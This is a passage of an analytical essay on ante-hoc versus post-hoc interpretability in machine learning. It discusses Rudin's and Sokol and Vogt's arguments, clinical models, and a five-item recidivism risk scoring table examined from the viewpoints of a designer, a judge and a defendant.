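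In Appendix C, Rudin also objects that counterfactuals ignore how hard a change would be for the person who has to make it. She imagines a rejected applicant who could have qualified either by reducing her debt by $5,000 and increasing her savings by half, or by finding a job that paid $500 more a week. The lender should tell her about the easier option, but it doesn't know which one that is. The applicant may not know either until she tries to get a higher salary.

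Rudin raises this objection against counterfactual explanations of black boxes, but seeing inside the model would not resolve it, because the model has no information about how hard each change would be for the person. Sokol and Flach suggest letting people choose which features a counterfactual may change. This would help the loan applicant if she has a fair idea of what each change would involve. It would not help the patient with three prior admissions, because the tree's only features are prior admissions and age, and the patient cannot change either.

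### Clinical and scientific models

The philosopher Thomas Grote also doubts that there is a clear line between the two kinds of explanation. In *The Allure of Simplicity* (2023), he considers a neural network that diagnoses a disease and an attention map that highlights the relevant parts of the image. He asks whether building the map into the network's last layers, rather than placing it on top, changes how faithful the explanation is, and where the boundary of a model lies.

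Rudin has a good defence of the network that classifies birds by comparing them with stored examples. The comparisons are part of the calculation that produces the prediction, so changing them can change the prediction. In contrast, someone could alter a map added to explain a finished network's diagnoses without changing those diagnoses. In Sokol and Vogt's terms, the comparisons are endogenous. However, a deep neural network still prepares the image for comparison, so the explanation covers only part of the calculation.

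Despite his doubts, Grote thinks that interpretability by design is the most promising approach for clinical medicine. He wants developers to be able to tell whether a model will still work in another hospital, and doctors to be able to tell when to overrule it. His main example is a network that Alina Barnett, Rudin and colleagues built to assess lesions in mammograms by comparing them with examples. On a standard measure of how well a test separates malignant from benign lesions, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, radiologists scored 0.91 and the network scored about 0.84. Grote notes that it is unclear how an unconstrained network would have compared and whether this design reduces doctors' errors, so his preference rests more on the design's promise than on evidence of clinical benefit.

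Sokol and Vogt hope that algorithms will make transparent models accessible to people without technical or medical knowledge. Grote thinks that interpreting such information would burden patients too much, and would rather they learn how the model works in general from doctors or consent forms. Such a general explanation may suit a patient deciding on treatment with a doctor, but it's less suitable for someone, such as a rejected loan applicant, who wants to challenge a particular decision and has nobody to interpret the model for her.

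Unlike Sokol and Vogt, Nick Oh defends post-hoc explanations that are only approximate. He argues in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) that scientists often learn from simplified models they know to be partly false. He compares an interpretable model, which simplifies the world, with a post-hoc explanation, which simplifies a black box. He thinks people who accept the first despite its imperfections should be able to accept the second, as long as they know its limits and test what it suggests.

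Oh's example is a study of type 2 diabetes by Klein and colleagues, who trained models on images of pancreatic tissue. The most accurate model relied on nerve structures and two kinds of cell other than the beta cells that researchers usually associate with the disease. The explanations also led the researchers to measure the distance between fat cells and the clusters of hormone-producing cells called islets. They found that the islets of people with diabetes were significantly closer to fat cells, after allowing for age, sex and body mass index. An imperfect explanation was useful here because the researchers could test the idea it suggested on the tissue.

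A defendant or patient usually has no such test. If a surrogate gives a false reason for a bail decision, the defendant may spend his hearing disputing a factor the model never used. Oh also overlooks a difference between the two kinds of simplification. An interpretable model can be wrong about the world, but a surrogate can also be wrong about the black box, which can itself be wrong about the world. Oh limits his defence to scientific research, so it doesn't conflict with Rudin's or Sokol and Vogt's rejection of surrogates for high-stakes decisions.

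## The five questions offered in place of a definition

Sokol and Vogt do not try to write a better definition of ante-hoc interpretability. In *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains* they offer five questions to ask about a model, with a particular application and audience in mind. Two of them are about the model:

- Are its components transparent?
- Does it process information sequentially or concurrently?

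The other three are about explaining it:

- Can people read it in parts?
- Where does the information in an explanation come from?
- Who does the reasoning: a person, an algorithm or both?

A model's components include its data, features and parameters. Features such as age and prior admissions are transparent, while the numbers in an embedding are not.

A decision tree processes information sequentially, because each answer determines the next question. Someone who follows one patient's path can ignore the rest of the tree. In a linear model, which processes information concurrently, every feature contributes to the total in any order, so a reader who skips one may get the wrong prediction.

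The question of where information comes from concerns its provenance and lineage. A doctor and an algorithm can share the reasoning. The algorithm shortens the rule that describes a patient's path through a decision tree, and the doctor judges whether the rule makes medical sense.

### Reading a model in parts

Generalised additive models work concurrently, but people can still read them in parts because each feature has its own curve. A doctor can study the curve for age without the one for blood pressure, and can ask why the risk suddenly drops at 65. She needs all the curves only to get a prediction.

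Rudin values sparse models because people can see how a few variables work together, which is a different benefit. The two benefits matter for models of different sizes, because a reader may be able to grasp five features at once but have to consider fifty a few at a time.

Rudin argues for sparsity by citing a limit on memory of seven items, plus or minus two, which comes from a 1956 paper by the psychologist George Miller. But an item can be a chunk of several smaller things. The letters CIAFBINSA are hard to remember until someone recognises the CIA, the FBI and the NSA, which leaves only three items. How much a reader can hold in memory therefore depends on what they already know. People can also form new chunks as they learn, so they may come to understand a model that was too big for them at first, provided they can study it piece by piece.

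Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, measured how much harder new chunks make an explanation for a reader. They wrote sets of rules by hand and told participants that a machine learning system had used them to recommend meals or medicines to aliens, a subject nobody already knew about. Participants had to work out a recommendation, check one, or decide whether changing one fact about the alien would affect whether a recommendation was right. The researchers recruited 900 people and analysed the answers of 367, having excluded most of the others for failing the practice questions.

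Some rule sets contained newly defined concepts that stood for combinations of conditions. Increasing the number of these concepts from one to five added roughly 20 seconds to the time people needed. Making the rules longer or more numerous added about 10 seconds, and repeating the same conditions in more rules made little difference. Naming and defining a concept separately, rather than spelling it out each time, also slowed people by about 13 seconds for medicines and 8 for meals. None of these variations significantly affected accuracy, which Lage and colleagues attribute to having told people to put accuracy before speed.

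The experiment left out the main benefits of dividing a model into named parts, so this result is weaker evidence against doing so than it seems. Participants needed every concept to reach the answer, so they could not save time by ignoring irrelevant ones. Each question was also about a different alien, which gave them little chance to learn a concept and use it again. The 20 seconds were therefore spent learning new chunks. A doctor who uses the same model every day would not have to keep spending that time, but a defendant who sees a model once would need all of it.

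### A scoring system for new arrests

Rudin's scoring system for the risk of a new arrest after prison is a good test of the five questions because it is about as simple as a useful model can be. Ustun and Rudin (2016), in *Learning Optimized Risk Scores*, present the same model. It has five items:

| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| Two or more prior arrests | 1 |
| Five or more prior arrests | 1 |
| Any prior arrest under a local ordinance | 1 |
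| Aged 18 to 24 at release | 1 |
| Aged 40 or over at release | −1 |

The total corresponds to a risk:

| Score | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 11.9% | 26.9% | 50.0% | 73.1% | 88.1% | 95.3% |

The items are transparent, at least to someone who knows that a local ordinance is a law made by a town or county. The percentages are less so. They look like the shares of people with each score whom the police arrested again, but they match a formula:

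risk = 1 / (1 + e^(1 − score)), where e is about 2.718.

The algorithm chose the points so that this formula would fit the data well, but the formula can produce only certain values. Ustun and Rudin's models for breast cancer and for telemarketing also contain risks of 11.9%, 26.9% and 50.0%.

The model works concurrently, since the items can be added in any order. But two of the items overlap, so someone with six prior arrests gets a point for both. A reader used to decision trees, where only one branch applies, might award just one point. *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning* (2020) contains a similar table for Kentucky with three overlapping items, for at least two, three and five prior arrests, so a person with five gets three points.

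People can read the scoring system in parts if they care only about points. To know how much an item changes the risk, they also need the rest of the score. Raising the score from 0 to 1 adds 23.1 percentage points to the risk of arrest, while raising it from 3 to 4 adds only 7.2. Each point multiplies the odds of arrest, the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, by about 2.7. The odds rise from 0.37 to 1 in the first case and from 7.4 to 20 in the second, but the risk at a score of 3 is already 88.1%, so it has little room to grow.

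The last two questions are easier to answer because all the information comes directly from the model and a person can do the reasoning on paper. An algorithm could still help by listing which corrections to someone's record would change the score.

### What a designer, a judge and a defendant could learn

A designer can learn the most, because she also knows how the algorithm, RiskSLIM, chose the points. It considers whole numbers from −10 to 10 for every available feature and minimises

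average logistic loss + λ × number of features with non-zero points.

Logistic loss is a penalty that grows when the model gives a low probability to what actually happened, and λ is the penalty for each additional item. The designer can lower λ to see whether a sixth item would improve the predictions. She can also retrain the model on different parts of the data to see whether it produces the same table. For several kinds of crime in Kentucky, *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning* reports that all five retrainings produced identical tables.

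Researchers have often designed scoring systems like this one for officials. *Interpretable Classification Models for Recidivism Prediction* (2015), part of the work that led to Rudin's table, uses features that police officers and judges can commonly obtain. A judge can see at once that the table omits the seriousness of the current crime, so she must consider it separately, without knowing how many points it would be worth.

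The judge could also draw a dangerous conclusion from the items about age. Suppose she is sentencing a 23-year-old with no prior arrests. He scores 1 if he leaves prison at 24, which gives a risk of 50.0%, and 0 if he leaves at 25, which gives 26.9%. She might infer that another year in prison would nearly halve his risk, but the model only compares people who left prison at different ages. Rudin warns that such models are not causal and that a variable's importance in them does not show what produces the outcome, but the table does not include this warning.

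A defendant can use the table to check his record. For example, a man who will be 24 at release and has two prior arrests on file, one of them under a local ordinance, scores 3, which corresponds to a risk of 88.1%. If the ordinance arrest was somebody else's, he loses the point for that item and the point for having two arrests, so his score falls to 1 and his risk to 50.0%. He could easily miss the second correction if he looked only at the row that mentions ordinances.

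If the record is right, he can't lower his predicted risk except by getting older. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) describes scoring systems that would give him another way to lower it. They include features that reflect how a prisoner responds to rehabilitation, and a constraint ensures that a good response lowers the predicted risk. The researchers justify the constraint by what prison staff expect, but it also benefits prisoners, who have reason to care whether their efforts count.

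### What the questions leave undecided

The five questions reveal difficulties that the phrase "interpretable model" would hide, such as the overlapping items and the changing effect of a point. They do not show whether a court should use the table. Sokol and Vogt provide no measures or thresholds, and no rule for models that suit one audience but not another. They make no recommendations because the right explanation depends on the context, and they concede that their list may be incomplete.

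Their reason is a good argument against setting a universal threshold. A limit of seven items would be too strict for a statistician and might be too generous for a frightened defendant. But they could still recommend a procedure for setting a threshold in each context. For example, a court could decide that defendants must be able to find an error in their own scores, give some of them records with planted errors, and require that a certain share succeed. Without such a procedure, a company could answer all five questions about its product honestly and still not learn whether anyone understands it.

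The five questions also leave out who the explainee is and what that person wants to know, although Sokol and Vogt criticise others for not specifying this. Users of the list have to supply this information each time.

Conflicts between audiences are easier to handle when they concern the explanation than when they concern the model. A court can explain the same model in different ways, showing the designer the odds and the defendant only his own items and how to correct them. But if judges want a short table and defendants want extra items about rehabilitation, somebody has to choose, because the court has only one model.

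### Testing whether an explanation is true and whether it works

Sokol and Vogt came closer to a procedure a year later. In *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?* (2024), a paper for the CHI conference on human–computer interaction, they propose separate tests for whether an explanation is technically correct and whether it is delivered effectively. An algorithm might extract a correct counterfactual, but a confusing display could keep users from understanding it. If researchers test only the finished system on users, they can't tell which part failed.

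They compare this to software testing. Programmers test each component on its own (unit tests), then groups of components (integration tests), then the whole application (system tests), and finally whether it meets its users' needs (acceptance tests). For the scoring system, a unit test might check that the program gives both points to someone with six prior arrests. An integration test might check that the program receives the right number of arrests from the court's records. A system test might check that the right score appears on the defendant's form. The acceptance test would check whether defendants can use that form to find a mistake.

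Correctness and effectiveness should be kept apart because an explanation can have one without the other. Sokol and Vogt consider a correct but ineffective explanation a wasted effort, and an effective but incorrect one dangerous. People may trust a system just because it offers an explanation, even an empty one. They cite a 1978 experiment in which people asked to skip the queue at a copying machine and gave reasons that contained no information. User studies alone could therefore rate a persuasive surrogate above a correct rule that people find harder to read.

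The separation also helps when a user rejects a correct explanation. Once researchers know that the explanation is true of the model, they can investigate whether the model is relying on a spurious pattern or the user is wrong about the subject.

According to Sokol and Vogt, ante-hoc methods would "only require context-specific social validation" because their output is inherently truthful. Such validation means testing the explanations with users in the setting where they will receive them. The word "only" understates the work left. By Sokol and Vogt's own account, user studies are expensive, hard to repeat and unlikely to generalise beyond their original setting. Algorithmic tests are cheaper, and researchers can add more of them later. A transparent model therefore spares its designers only the cheaper tests, and not all of those, since somebody still has to check any program that extracts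 explanations from the model. Sokol and Vogt also cite Bell and colleagues' finding that people misread decision trees, so they know that user tests of transparent models can go badly.

Their advice on counterfactuals is harder to defend. They say that designers of a new counterfactual algorithm need to test only its technical properties, because researchers have already tested this type of explanation thoroughly with people. This conflicts with their warning that results from tests with people may not transfer from one use to another. It also fits poorly with a study that Xuan, Small, Sokol and others published the same year, in which people shown a counterfactual did little better than guessing.

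### Work since 2024

Other researchers seem to have made little direct use of the five questions. Recent work on ante-hoc interpretability still tends to classify models by their structure, as Di Marino, Bevilacqua and colleagues do in a 2025 survey, *Ante-Hoc Methods for Interpretable Deep Models*. They reviewed 26 main studies of neural networks with interpretable components. They call interpretability "strong" if the interpretable component contributes directly to the network's output and "weak" if it only influences training. This distinction concerns where an explanation comes from and does not take its reader into account.

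Di Marino and colleagues do consider readers under another heading of their survey. They hold that a good explanation is "social", meaning that it takes its audience into account. They mark all ten networks that compare images with stored examples as guaranteeing this property, including the one that Rudin and her colleagues built to classify birds. They reason that even non-experts can easily understand such images. That is plausible for birds, but a patient who sees her mammogram beside a stored example may notice that two lesions look alike without knowing whether the resemblance matters. Di Marino and colleagues also report that researchers have proposed most of these methods on experimental data sets in laboratory settings, so there is little basis for a guarantee about patients.

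Sokol and Vogt have not always kept to their own distinction either. In *Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making*, Sokol, Fackler and Vogt (2025) write that constraints on the form of ante-hoc interpretable models guarantee the models' "human intelligibility". In 2023 Sokol and Vogt had argued that such constraints do not guarantee this for most audiences. The 2025 remark is brief and the article is mainly about why doctors seldom use medical AI, so it may be loose wording rather than a change of mind.

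The rest of that article describes problems that transparency cannot solve. Sokol and colleagues imagine two patients, one recovering and one getting worse, whose measurements are identical at one moment. A model given only those measurements makes the same prediction for both, although one patient is ready to go home and the other will soon need critical care. A transparent model would also give them the same explanation. A doctor might notice from the explanation that the model ignores how the measurements have changed, but the designers would have to give the model different data to fix this.

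They also point out that doctors safely use laboratory tests and magnetic resonance imaging without understanding in depth how they work. Manufacturers, regulators and trained staff take responsibility for the equipment's reliability. If hospitals could arrange the same for predictive models, a doctor might not need to understand every model she uses, and the first question would be who does. This arrangement would help a defendant less, because he may want to dispute the score itself, and a certificate that the system is reliable would not let him do that.
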